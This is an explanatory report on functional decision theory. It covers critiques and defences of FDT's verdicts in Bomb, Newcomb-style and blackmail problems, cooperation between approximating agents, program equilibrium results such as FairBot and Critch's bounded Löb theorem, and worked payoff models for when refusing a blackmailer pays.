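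Kollin accepts something similar about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is only a very good psychologist, Kollin's argument about the twins may apply, and FDT might recommend taking both boxes. If the predictor simulates the agent perfectly, FDT recommends taking one box. If the predictor approximates the agent's own approximation, its model depends on her function, which he thinks is a good reason to take one box.

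Kollin doesn't discuss Bomb, but the same reasoning applies to it. The predictor in Bomb simulated the agent, including her flaws, so its forecast depends on whatever imperfect function she computes. Under Kollin's graph, two similar strangers no longer cooperate, but an agent who sees the bomb should still take Left if the predictor is as accurate as the story claims. Approximation would then remove some of FDT's most appealing advice without removing any of its worst advice.

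This argument depends on drawing the graph as Kollin does. A commenter under his post replies that he takes "some supposed rules of logical nodes a little too seriously". People add logical nodes to a causal model so that it predicts the results of their decisions well, and agents with different concerns may reasonably draw different nodes. On this account, one node labelled "how people like us reason about this dilemma", with an error rate for each player, could be a good model of two approximators. If each player follows the shared reasoning 90% of the time, changing its conclusion from defection to cooperation raises each player's chance of cooperating from 10% to 90%.

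Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the commenter than to Kollin. In a footnote, they say they refer to a shared logical object only to simplify their explanation, and could equally have written that the decision-makers depend on each other. They take no position on whether such objects exist.

A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* suggests that an agent using ordinary methods for learning causes might arrive at a graph with something like FDT's dependencies by accident. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself would see the copy's moves always match its own. It might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers with no causal link. The commenter admits that such an accident isn't a principled foundation.

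Treating nodes as practical choices removes Kollin's proof that FDT defects, but it doesn't show that FDT cooperates. A player could draw the shared node because she likes what follows from it. To check that it belongs there, she needs to know whether her deliberation now could come out differently without her opponent's also changing. For two approximators, the answer is often "partly". The same commenter imagines that one Scot in ten read a fairy tale as a child, and that an agent's reason for taking both boxes comes from that tale. If she imagines reaching a different conclusion, she may also have to imagine that tenth of the Scots reaching it, but not the others. A graph could include such shared fragments of reasoning, but nobody has worked out how to find them.

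### When two machines compute the same function

Kollin assumes that it is at least clear when two functions are exactly the same. MacAskill's example of two calculators with opposite signs puts even that in doubt, because he thinks whether they compute the same function depends on how people read their displays. He adds that the same problem would affect any account of when two algorithms are similar. If FDT's supporters instead say that a prediction depends on the agent's decision in some looser sense, he thinks they need to explain that sense before anyone can check the claim. Without that explanation, he says, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

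Pragmatic FDT counts the two calculators as a match because a reversible translation converts one's answers into the other's. That works for reversed signs but not for rounding. Many different sums round to 7300, so nobody can recover the exact answer from the rounded one. Bounded agents also lose information when they simplify, so two approximators will rarely match under an exact translation, except perhaps over a narrow range of situations.

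The commenter who described the fairy tale gives two further answers to MacAskill. First, other questions also require facts about which computation a physical system carries out. Whether an animal is suffering, for example, may depend on what its brain computes rather than what it is made of, and someone who denies that there are such facts has to give up this approach to the mind. Second, the dependencies can be subjective, as probabilities are for many statisticians. Two reasonable agents may disagree about which processes depend on their choice, just as they may assign different probabilities to the same event. The commenter nevertheless agrees that a satisfactory account mustn't make the US economy depend on someone's decision just because the two happen to share a structure, and regards this as one of the main obstacles.

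We can also apply a practical test by asking whether working out one machine's answer would save effort in working out the other's. It would for MacAskill's calculators, whatever the minus sign means. It would save some effort for the two that take shortcuts, since 7300 on one leaves only three possible displays on the other. The test gives degrees of similarity, which approximators need. But it measures what one answer reveals about another, so an agent who relied on it would be close to Kollin's evidential version.

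MacAskill has a more basic worry about what else changes when an agent imagines that a mathematical truth is false. He argues that if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, the rest of mathematics and the laws of physics would collapse, so the agent would have to imagine a world without atoms. No supporter of FDT wants that, so they have to explain why only the convenient parts change. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* treats the need for a theory of such impossible suppositions as a challenge separate from FDT's counterintuitive verdicts.

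### Programs that read each other

Different algorithms can cooperate even if none of this is settled, provided the players can inspect each other. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player is a program that can read both programs' source code before moving. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither side could do better by submitting a different one. His simplest example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate in a single round, and if either is replaced with a different program, the remaining copy defects.

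This program has the fragility that Kollin attributes to FDT. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy would make the two defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. They would also defect if one were written in C++ and the other in Python.

A more tolerant program bases its choice on what its opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. In 2014, Bárász and colleagues described such a program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. According to *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma*, on the blog Technically Exists, they also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. FairBot would cooperate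 with that program and miss an easy gain. Both agents could search through proofs of unlimited length, so no real computer could run them.

Critch's FairBotₖ is a bounded version of FairBot. It searches for a proof of fewer than k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it doesn't. Two copies cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This is far from obvious, because each copy's decision seems to depend on the other deciding first. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, all of them either expected both to search until they ran out of room and then defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

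Let p be the statement that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy.

1. If p has a proof of fewer than k characters, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, which makes p true. This is clear from the code, so the proof system can prove the statement "if p has a short proof, then p is true".
2. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, concerns statements for which a proof system can prove "if this is provable, it is true". It implies that the system can then prove the statement itself.
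3. Critch showed that a version of the theorem still holds when proofs have a limited length. So for every k above some threshold, p is true and both programs cooperate.

Critch proves the theorem by constructing a sentence ψ that refers to itself and amounts to "if ψ has a short proof, then p". Suppose ψ has a short proof. The system can check that proof, and combining the proof with the check gives a proof of p that is still short enough for FairBotₖ to find. By step 1, p is then true. So if ψ has a short proof, p is true. This is the statement ψ, so the system has proved ψ. The proof covers every large k at once, and applying it to a particular k adds only a few characters for each digit of k. So ψ has a short proof, and p is true.

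The result extends to programs that differ from each other. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and if its limit on proof length is higher against opponents with longer code. With an efficient proof system, this limit has to grow only slightly faster than the length of the code. Any two fair programs cooperate once their limits are large enough, whatever language or style they are written in. FairBot also never cooperates with a defector, because there is no sound proof that a defector cooperates.

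Each program still needs the other's complete code and a good deal of proof-searching capacity. The theorem guarantees that a threshold for this capacity exists but doesn't specify how large it is. No computer could try every possible text of even a few hundred characters, so a practical FairBot would need a more efficient way to search.

The program in Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) doesn't use proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the simulated opponent does, which works for any opponent whose code can be run. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another one inside it, but sooner or later one of them cooperates without simulating and all the others copy it. With ε at 1%, this takes about 100 levels on average. In Critch's game, each player gets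 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An opponent that always defects against Oesterheld's program gets 1 + 2ε on average, or 1.02, so it would do better to cooperate and get 2.

Players may need to see even less than that. In *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld and colleagues let each player observe a single number indicating how similar they are. A player can then adopt the rule "cooperate if we are similar enough". Someone who secretly adopts a different rule, such as always defecting, risks showing up as dissimilar. With Critch's payoffs, and assuming that players with the same rule always show up as similar enough, a secret defector gets 3 if she does too and 1 if she doesn't. Defecting leaves her worse off on average if she shows up as dissimilar more than half the time. The paper reports that simple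 machine-learning methods can learn to cooperate in this setting.

These results show that bounded agents with different code can cooperate in a single round. They are weaker evidence about FDT, because none of these programs computes what would follow if its own function had a different output. A programmer who accepts CDT has good reason to submit FairBot, because the opponent will read the program she submits, so her choice has ordinary causal effects. She would regret it only if she could switch to defection after the opponent had finished reading.

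| Basis for cooperation | What each player must see or know | Does it depend on FDT? |
|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's test for identical code | The other's complete code | No |
| FairBot and PrudentBot, from Bárász and colleagues | The other's complete code, with no limit on proofs | No, though it inspired a related theory |
| Critch's fair programs | The other's complete code, with enough room for proofs | No |
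| Oesterheld's simulating program | A version of the other program that it can run | No |
| Similarity-based cooperation | One number for how similar the players are | No |
| FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares state it | That both compute the same function, or an account of partial dependence | Yes |
| Kollin's evidential version | That the two approximations are correlated | On a variant of it |

Mutual inspection can still help a follower of FDT. Suppose an approximator meets FairBot and each can read the other's code. If she cooperates, FairBot can in principle prove it and cooperate too, so she gets 2. If she defects, FairBot can't prove that she cooperates, so it defects and she gets 1. FairBot's move depends on what she does, not on how she decides, so it doesn't matter that she approximates FDT in her own way. Critch makes a similar point about two FairBots in separate rooms. No program can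 defect while FairBot cooperates with it, so neither FairBot loses by not printing "defect" at the last moment, when its opponent can no longer react.

This works only if she is simple enough for FairBot to prove what she will do. Shortcuts and rules of thumb can easily make a program harder to analyse, and a person has no source code for FairBot to read.

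## Third view: the extreme advice survives approximation

An agent who approximates FDT but doubts the predictor, or can't bring herself to take the box with the bomb, will pay $100 and live. People on both sides of the debate agree that FDT nevertheless recommends taking Left in Bomb as MacAskill describes it. Critics of FDT think this advice is wrong no matter how few people follow it. Some defenders think it is right, and that a limited agent should try to become someone who would follow it.

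### Guaranteed Payoffs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and what each of her acts would get her, should choose the act with the highest utility. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility, because she has no probabilities to weigh.

Someone who sees the bomb is in this position. She knows that Left will kill her and Right will cost her $100, and she would much rather lose the $100. FDT violates the principle by recommending Left. CDT and EDT both comply here because they treat what she has seen as settled.

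MacAskill considers the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of a fact about the world. He replies that a person does give a probability of 1 to anything that is part of her evidence, and adds that a similar principle could cover near-certainty. If she is 99.9% sure that the bomb is real and values her life at $10 million, taking Left costs her $9,990,000 on average, so a little doubt after looking makes no practical difference.

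That calculation uses the probabilities she holds after seeing the bomb, and FDT's defenders reject this step. Abram Demski, the commenter who came up with the Scottish fairy tale, replies under the critique that FDT could accept a version of Guaranteed Payoffs for agents who were certain from the start. The agent in Bomb was not certain from the start, because the story gives the predictor an error rate. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that FDT recommends Left, calls Left the right decision, and denies that every decision theory has to respect Guaranteed Payoffs.

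### Why critics dismiss rarity

In June 2026, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog argued that FDT can't be excused on the grounds that its followers would almost never see the bomb. A theory of rational choice has to advise the person who is in the situation, and it doesn't help her that few others ever will be. Some defenders had complained that it was unfair to describe her as burning "for no benefit", because she benefits from being disposed to take Left. The blogger replied that when she acts, she knows the act will bring her nothing. The same goes for the woman who must cut off her leg thirty years after the predictor woke her, because by then the chance that she is awake is already 100%.

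In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz rules out two other replies in a case of blackmail. He assumes that the predictor is extremely reliable but fallible, so a follower of FDT can't reply that she would never be in the bad situation. He also assumes that she will never face anything similar again, so her sacrifice can't protect her later. She can no longer avoid the situation. Schwarz admits this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

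He also describes a case that requires no rare event or superhuman predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father might have had none, and the man might not exist. FDT therefore recommends that the man have children.

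FDT recommends having children only if the son's choice is linked closely enough to his father's. Suppose the son's life is worth 100 to him without children and 60 with them. Let q be the probability that his father's choice depended on the same output as his own, and suppose that his father would otherwise have had children. The policy of having children is worth 60, and the policy of having none is worth (1 − q) × 100, so having children is better if q is above 40%. Two people who approximate FDT are probably linked much more weakly than that, so approximation could spare the son the recommendation to have children. It doesn't help a father and son who follow the theory exactly, and even then the son's reasoning looks odd, because he already knows that he was born.

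### The price of a good policy

Demski compares the complaint about Bomb to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The bet now looks bad, but it was still the best one available. On this account, an updateless theory does best in the sense that its policy has the highest expected utility under the agent's prior, the probabilities she held before she observed anything.

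The comparison is not quite right, because the gambler has already lost the money, while the agent in front of the bomb hasn't yet lost anything. She is more like a gambler who has lost a bet and is deciding whether to leave without paying. A defender can answer that nobody takes bets from people who do that. But this is an argument for having a reputation for paying, which is no use to the agent because she is the last person in the universe.

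Demski also thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the construction. We should then judge agents by how they do across all the situations the construction can produce. By that measure, agents who would take Left in Bomb do better, because hardly any of them ever see a bomb. If the problem had a bomb and a fee but no predictor, FDT would recommend Right too.

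He points out that this comparison doesn't depend on FDT's puzzling suppositions about mathematics. Game theorists already distinguish the plan that is best as judged from the start of a game from one that is also best at every point the game might reach. An updateless theory selects the first, while CDT requires the second.

MacAskill doubts that the prior should have this authority. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tried both and prefers hummus. He argues that her prior would still favor avocado, and that following it would be absurd. Demski replies that she should use the prior to compare policies. Even by her prior, "eat whichever I turn out to like" beats "always eat avocado", so she should choose hummus. That answers the example, and in most situations the best policy is to respond to what one learns. But when a prediction of how she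 would respond to one observation affects what happens to her elsewhere, the best policy by her prior can conflict with the choice that looks best after she learns something. The sandwich example doesn't show which to follow in those cases.

Another exchange under the critique suggests that the answer depends on what the agent cares about. If the predictor simulated her with a bomb in view, she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Suppose she cares only about herself, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so the choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. She should therefore take Right.

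Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness. It assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person is "me", so an agent who follows it cares about her copies as well as herself. The commenter who raises this problem thinks it matters for people, who plausibly have such selfish values, but not for machines, whose designers needn't give them such values. A second commenter replies that even a selfish person would have wanted to bind herself to Left before she opened her eyes. Both agree that if she didn't bind herself, it is rational for her to take Right.

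Bentham's Bulldog makes a related point against defenders who argue that the agent might be the simulation. We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and then the agent knows she isn't the simulation. And even a self-interested simulation would have no reason to save money for someone outside it.

### A commitment made in advance

Some defenders would rather stop calling the advice "rational" than abandon it. Schmied's (2026) Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, argues as follows.

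1. Everyone agrees that it sometimes pays to bind oneself in advance. The hitchhiker would gladly bind herself to pay the driver.
2. Nobody can foresee every such case. So a person should commit now, once, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied calls this the great commitment.
3. Someone who has made it acts as FDT recommends. She doesn't have to believe that she can change the past, or that taking Left is rational. Decision theory studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies how people should make their future selves act irrationally.
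4. Everyone should therefore make the great commitment as soon as possible. Schmied considers this tautological.

He tests the idea on a new version of Bomb in which the penalty for taking Right is smaller. Right contains a glitter bomb, and anyone who takes it will spend a few hours cleaning the living room. The new version also specifies something MacAskill's text left open, which is that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a live bomb in Left. The predictor is still wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. People take far greater risks for far smaller benefits whenever they cross a road, so most would have to admit that they would have committed to Left.

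Schmied then imagines the scene from the agent's point of view. She panics, weeps and reaches for Right, but can't bring herself to betray her past self. She takes Left and burns to death. He hopes this makes it at least conceivable that a real person would do the same.

He concedes that whether anyone could keep the commitment with her life at stake is an empirical question. As evidence that people can bind themselves at all, he notes that telling yourself at night to get up early can get you out of bed in the morning. A commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, argues the opposite. If you resolve to wash the dishes tomorrow, you still have to decide tomorrow whether to wash them, and you can ignore your earlier resolution as you might ignore anyone else's advice. Neither example is strong evidence about what someone facing a bomb would do.

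The commitment is also less obviously good than Schmied claims. A limited person who makes a vague promise to honour every commitment worth making may not correctly identify which ones those are, and Schmied leaves the details to later research.

Like the causal agent that rewrites itself, someone who chooses commitments for their effects also has no reason to make them cover a prediction that was made earlier, such as the one in Bomb. Schmied replies in a note that this doesn't matter, because nobody has modelled people closely enough before they committed. That is probably true of real life, but in Bomb the predictor, now dead, modelled the agent that closely before any commitment.

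A limited agent would also lose very little by making an exception to her loyalty to her past self when she faces certain death. With the exception, she would lose $100 or an afternoon to vacuuming when she met a predictor like this one, but without it she would die whenever someone told her a false story and the bomb was real. An engineer who wanted her to do well over her lifetime would probably build in the exception, at least if nobody could exploit it by threatening her.

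Schmied considers his framing an improvement on MacAskill's global CDT because dispositions and rules help only in situations a person could take into account when forming them. He regards them as rough human approximations of being updateless. Even so, he thinks commitment theory ultimately fails because nobody can avoid metaphysics. According to the introduction to *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series that includes the essay, the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, which the series goes on to defend. A critic can therefore make the great commitment and still reject FDT.

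### Doubting the set-up

In another note, Schmied remarks that anyone who met such a scene in real life should rethink her assumptions and seriously wonder whether she had gone crazy. A quick calculation supports this. If someone is sure that she would take Left, and the story is true, she had a one in 10²⁴ chance of seeing the bomb. Suppose she had also allowed a one in a trillion chance that the story was false and that she would see a bomb whatever she was like. Once she sees the bomb, she should think it a trillion times more likely that the story is false than that the predictor has made a mistake.

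Most people would find a third explanation even more likely, which is that they were wrong about themselves. A good predictor would put a bomb in Left if it expected the agent to lose her nerve and take Right. So if she had given herself even a 1% chance of doing that, the bomb should now make her almost certain that she will.

Under FDT, she can't simply act on these new probabilities, but the doubts she had before she looked do count. Nearly everyone's doubts would have exceeded the one in 100,000 needed to make Right the better policy, so a real person could avoid the bomb and still be following FDT.

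This saves the follower but doesn't answer the critics. Schmied acknowledges as much, since the problem stipulates what the agent believes.

CDT's escapes have the same limitation. A follower of CDT can cooperate in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma if she has a little doubt about her opponent, but she defects in every round if we stipulate common knowledge that both players follow CDT. So a critic who holds FDT to the exact details of Bomb must also hold CDT to the exact details of the ten-round game. If anything, followers of FDT escape Bomb more easily, since they need only 0.001% doubt, while followers of CDT need about 5% in the ten-round game. The leg case is harder for followers of FDT to escape because, with the values used earlier, the woman must think it at least 90% likely that the forecast didn't depend on her, though someone who heard that story in real life might well think so.

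Once we judge both theories by the same test, the critics have to show that FDT's worst advice is worse than CDT's. MacAskill thinks it clearly is, and many people will agree with him about the bomb. But an agent can follow CDT and satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs and still be certain to lose money. The buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid a purchase he could simply refuse on Tuesday is sure to lose, but he never violates the principle because he is never certain what the boxes contain.

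### Acts, policies and dispositions

MacAskill thinks the two sides are partly talking past each other because they judge different things. An act is what someone does on one occasion. A policy covers every situation that might arise, so we can judge it before knowing which one will. A disposition is a lasting trait, such as trustworthiness, that affects what a person does in many situations, including unforeseen ones.

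MacAskill also separates the standard for success from the method of achieving it. A chess player wins by checkmate, but a beginner who thought only about checkmate would play worse than one who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Likewise, even if utilitarianism were true, someone might do more good by never thinking in utilitarian terms. As MacAskill reads them, CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seem to look for the best method of deciding and then call an act right if it conforms to that method. Rule consequentialists similarly judge rules by their results and acts by the rules. MacAskill finds it odd to present FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT if this is what it does.

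| What is being judged in Bomb | Critics of FDT | Defenders of FDT |
|---|---|---|
| The act, once the bomb is in view | Take Right | Take Left, because the best policy requires it |
| The policy, before the forecast | Left can be the better policy | Left is the better policy |
| The disposition, over a lifetime | Whatever works best in the agent's world | For Schmied, loyalty to what one would have committed to |

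There is little disagreement about policies. Bentham's Bulldog grants that something like FDT might describe the dispositions people would want to have, but insists that this is a separate matter from rationality. A commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* similarly argues that CDT identifies the best act in a given situation, while FDT identifies the best decision algorithm across all situations. On this view, Newcomb's problem seems paradoxical because the best algorithm performs an act that isn't the best one.

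Cognitive limits matter most for dispositions, because it is pointless to recommend one that no human brain could have. The right policy for an ideal agent in Bomb doesn't depend on how well anyone can carry it out. Demski accepts that limits can make the best procedure for a real agent differ from FDT, but replies that this problem mostly disappears if we ask only which output would be best in one particular situation. His reply preserves FDT's verdict on Bomb for both ideal and limited agents, so the critics' objection to that verdict also remains.

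The main remaining disagreement is whether an act is right because the best policy requires it. Demski thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best acts. He argues that CDT and EDT fail this test because their followers would often choose FDT for problems they face later, whereas a follower of FDT would keep FDT. Others dispute that a follower of FDT would keep it in games where the players have different positions. The critics see no need for procedures, policies and acts to agree, so they can accept that it would be good to be a person who takes Left and still call taking Left a mistake.

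Philosophers also debate this issue in cases without predictors. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, that is, can stick to a plan that conflicts with her current preferences. Some rest on the claim that it can be rational not to reconsider. In others, the premise is that a way of deliberating is valuable, and the conclusion is that acting on it is rational. Schwarz suggests why predictor cases are special. When we expect a plan that is rational to choose to be rational to carry out, we assume that having a choice between plans doesn't make our options likelier to be worse, but with a predictor it can.

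People who agree to judge policies must still decide from which moment to judge them. The agent in Bomb has to judge from before the forecast, and the man deciding whether to have children has to judge from before he was born. An approximator who began following FDT as an adult might reasonably judge only from that point, and would then honour fewer of the commitments that an ideal follower would.

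### Which problems count

Another disagreement is about what it means for one theory's followers to do better. Schwarz distinguishes two measures. If we compare people in the same situation, CDT wins easily in Bomb, because its followers survive. If we also count which situations people get into, FDT often wins. An engineer designing an agent would want the second measure, but her choice of theory would still depend on the environment, since someone might punish every agent that followed FDT. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent that followed CDT and cared about other people, so that it would cooperate with its twin out of concern for the twin.

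Bentham's Bulldog describes an environment in which FDT does badly because a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answers this example using a version called Newcomb's Revenge, in which the agent can also take $1,000 directly. The predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent in what looks like an ordinary Newcomb's problem. The simulated follower of FDT takes one box, so the real one gets only $1,000, while a follower of CDT gets $1,001,000. But if both the real and the simulated agents know that this game might be going on, FDT recommends taking both boxes in the simulation, and its follower also gets $1,001,000. So she does worse than the follower of CDT only if the predictor deceives her simulated self.

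The post adds that every such trick has a mirror image. In "Newcomb's Apology", the predictor rewards people who would take one box, so an FDT agent gets $1,001,000 and a CDT agent gets $1,000. If problems of this kind come in matching pairs and we weight both members equally, they cancel out. That leaves the "fair" problems, in which agents know the set-up and predictors respond only to the agents' choices. According to the post, FDT wins many of these.

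The argument is a good answer to contrived punishments but a weaker defence of FDT in general, because the weights are an assumption. In the real world, the two members of a pair needn't be equally common, and people probably reward promise-keepers more often than they punish them. One commenter also objects that Newcomb's problem is unfair by another reasonable definition, since the predictor penalises people for picking the most useful option. Bomb also appears to be fair by the post's rules, so winning at fair problems would include burning to death in Bomb.

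Defenders of FDT don't always accept average success as the test either. Bentham's Bulldog describes a world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and to fall ill. People who follow EDT tend not to smoke, so they are healthier on average. Supporters of FDT reply that these people give up smoking for nothing, because abstaining has no effect on the lesion. That reply is reasonable, but it means that FDT's supporters too count only some average advantages in a theory's favor.

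*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* is more convincing about everyday cases. Employers, lenders and drivers all try to work out whether someone will keep her word once they have helped her. People constantly reveal what rules they follow, and some have published long essays saying they wouldn't pay the driver. A commenter objects that a driver who reads a hitchhiker's face isn't running her algorithm, so FDT wouldn't recommend that she pay. If that is right, FDT recommends the sacrifice in Bomb, where a predictor simulated the agent, but doesn't recommend that she keep her word in the ordinary situations where doing so would benefit her most.

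## Threats when neither side predicts the other well

Threats are probably where FDT's advice is most likely to matter in ordinary life. Hardly anyone will meet a predictor like the one in Bomb, but people and companies do receive threats, and a blackmailer has a reason to work out first whether the victim will pay. Real blackmailers are poor predictors, though, and their victims can't be sure what the blackmailers will do either.

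### One dollar to avert ruin

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Under CDT you pay, because he has already made the threat and you would rather lose $1 than everything. FDT recommends refusing, because if your decision function returned "refuse", the blackmailer would probably have foreseen it and left you alone. Schwarz doesn't see how this is relevant once the threat has arrived.

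Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost him and his victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. He has written a program that will publish it unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours, and he can't stop the program once it is running. He starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. The program makes his threat believable. Without it, a blackmailer who followed CDT would have no reason to publish after a refusal, since he would lose $1,000,000 and gain nothing. A victim who followed CDT could then refuse too, if she knew this.

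Once the program is running, a follower of CDT pays. A follower of FDT reasons that if she paid, she would lose $1,000, and that if she refused, the blackmailer would never have started the program, so she refuses. Schwarz objects in his referee's comments that this reasoning judges refusal by situations in which she has nothing to refuse, because nobody has threatened her. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the conclusion is odd, but they accept it for the same reason that they accept leaving the $1,000 in the transparent boxes problem.

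The defender of pragmatic FDT turns Bomb into a case of this kind. A criminal can encrypt a company's data, which corresponds to putting the bomb in Left. The company can pay $100 to recover the data, which corresponds to taking Right, or refuse and suffer a large loss. The criminal also loses if the company refuses, because he has wasted his work and attracted the police, so he attacks only companies that he predicts will pay. His potential loss is the only new element, and it gives the predictor a motive that MacAskill's story lacks. A company that refuses and loses its data looks much less strange than a woman who walks into a fire, although both are following a policy that usually prevents the threat.

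### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of the problem in which the mechanical blackmailer always threatens people who would pay and sometimes mistakenly threatens people who would refuse. If he threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. Above an error rate of 0.1%, it recommends paying. The paper gives 0.011% as an example of a rate at which the victim should pay, but this is evidently a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost her only $110 on average.

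The following model, which is this report's own, lets the blackmailer make mistakes about both kinds of people. He threatens only those he expects to pay, and he is right with probability a, whichever policy the victim has. Paying costs c, and the executed threat costs L. Then

- the policy of paying costs a × c on average;
- the policy of refusing costs (1 − a) × L on average.

Refusing is better when (1 − a) × L < a × c, which simplifies to a > L/(L + c). The table shows the results if the executed threat would cost $1,000,000.

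| Demand | Accuracy above which refusing is better | Average cost of paying if a is 95% | Average cost of refusing if a is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 99.9999% | $0.95 | $50,000 |
| $1,000 | 99.9% | $950 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | 91% | $95,000 | $50,000 |
| $500,000 | 67% | $475,000 | $50,000 |

Refusing to pay looks most absurd when the demand is tiny, but FDT recommends refusing a tiny demand only if the blackmailer is extremely accurate. It recommends sacrificing everything to save $1 only if he errs less than about once in a million cases. Against a less accurate blackmailer, FDT recommends paying the dollar, so an approximator who pays is still doing what the theory recommends. For a demand of $100,000, he needs to be right only 91% of the time, but many people would think it reasonable to refuse a demand that large. How well people can predict each other is an empirical question.

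As in Newcomb's problem, the blackmailer's accuracy matters only to the extent that his forecast depends on the victim's decision function, and an ordinary person's forecast may not. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, discusses Soares's argument that people reveal how they make decisions through small facial expressions, and that others act on what they see. DiGiovanni replies that someone deciding what to do already knows a good deal about her own character and how she is managing her expression. Once she takes that into account, her choice tells her little more about what the other person saw. A blackmailer who noticed last month that his victim was nervous may have made a good guess, but being brave today doesn't change how nervous she was then. A supporter of FDT could answer that her nervousness came from the same habits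 of thought that now incline her to pay. That may be partly true, but then only part of the blackmailer's accuracy counts in favour of refusing.

### What the model leaves out

Some blackmailers threaten everybody without predicting who will pay. Suppose they make up a share u of all blackmailers, the rest predict perfectly, and the victim can't tell which kind she faces. If the demand is $100,000 and she would lose $1,000,000 if the threat were carried out, a policy of paying costs $100,000 and a policy of refusing costs u × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing is better only if u is below 10%. If the other blackmailers are right just 95% of the time, that limit falls to slightly under 5%. For a demand of $1, the limit is one in a million even if they predict perfectly.

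Under FDT, a victim who knows that a blackmailer threatens everybody should pay him, because refusing wouldn't have prevented the threat. This gives other blackmailers a reason to look indiscriminate, since followers of FDT will pay if they are convinced that victims' likely responses don't affect what the blackmailer does.

The model also includes only one payment, but a blackmailer who has been paid may come back for more. Suppose he makes the same demand again with probability r after each payment, and the victim keeps paying. Her expected total payment is then c/(1 − r) instead of c. If r is 50%, a demand of $100,000 costs her $200,000 on average, and refusing is the better policy when he is right more than 83% of the time instead of 91%. If r is above 90%, paying costs more than letting him carry out the threat, so a follower of CDT refuses as well. She may also refuse because she wants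 to protect her reputation or has bound herself in advance.

Institutions face the same choice between judging each demand separately and keeping to a rule. In *Act Utilitarianism, Rule Utilitarianism, Rebellion, Resistance*, Sunstein (2026) connects the question of how people and institutions should respond to extortion with the debate between act and rule utilitarians. He thinks the question arose starkly in 2025, when the Trump administration tried to punish law firms, universities and others. A university that gives in might get the best result in that dispute but make the next university a more tempting target. This is an ordinary causal effect, so CDT also counts it if the first university cares what happens to the second.

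Refusing to pay blackmailers protects an agent only if others recognise that she would refuse. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100,000 and threatens 90% of the people who would pay. He also threatens 40% of those who would refuse, because he often mistakes them for payers, and each refuser he threatens loses $1,000,000. Payers then lose $90,000 on average, and refusers lose $400,000. The agent would do better to look like a refuser but pay if threatened, although a blackmailer who was good at spotting this would threaten her too.

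The problem is worse for an approximator who can't reliably refuse. Suppose she pays $100,000 nine times out of ten and refuses the tenth time. A blackmailer who knows this may well threaten her. If he does, she loses 0.9 × $100,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $190,000 on average. She would lose only $100,000 if she always paid, and nothing if he knew she always refused. Following FDT occasionally can therefore be worse here than not following it at all, whereas in Newcomb's problem an approximator who took one box most of the time got most of the benefit.

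But her unreliability in following FDT can also protect her from a blackmailer who would be ruined along with her, though not from one who risks little. Let s be the chance that she refuses, and K his loss if she does. He expects to profit only if (1 − s) × c > s × K, or s < c/(c + K). In mechanical blackmail he stands to gain $1,000 and lose $1,000,000, so he should leave her alone if he thinks there is even a 0.1% chance that she will refuse. If he demanded $100,000 and a refusal cost him only $10,000 of wasted effort, he would threaten anyone who was less than 91% likely to refuse.

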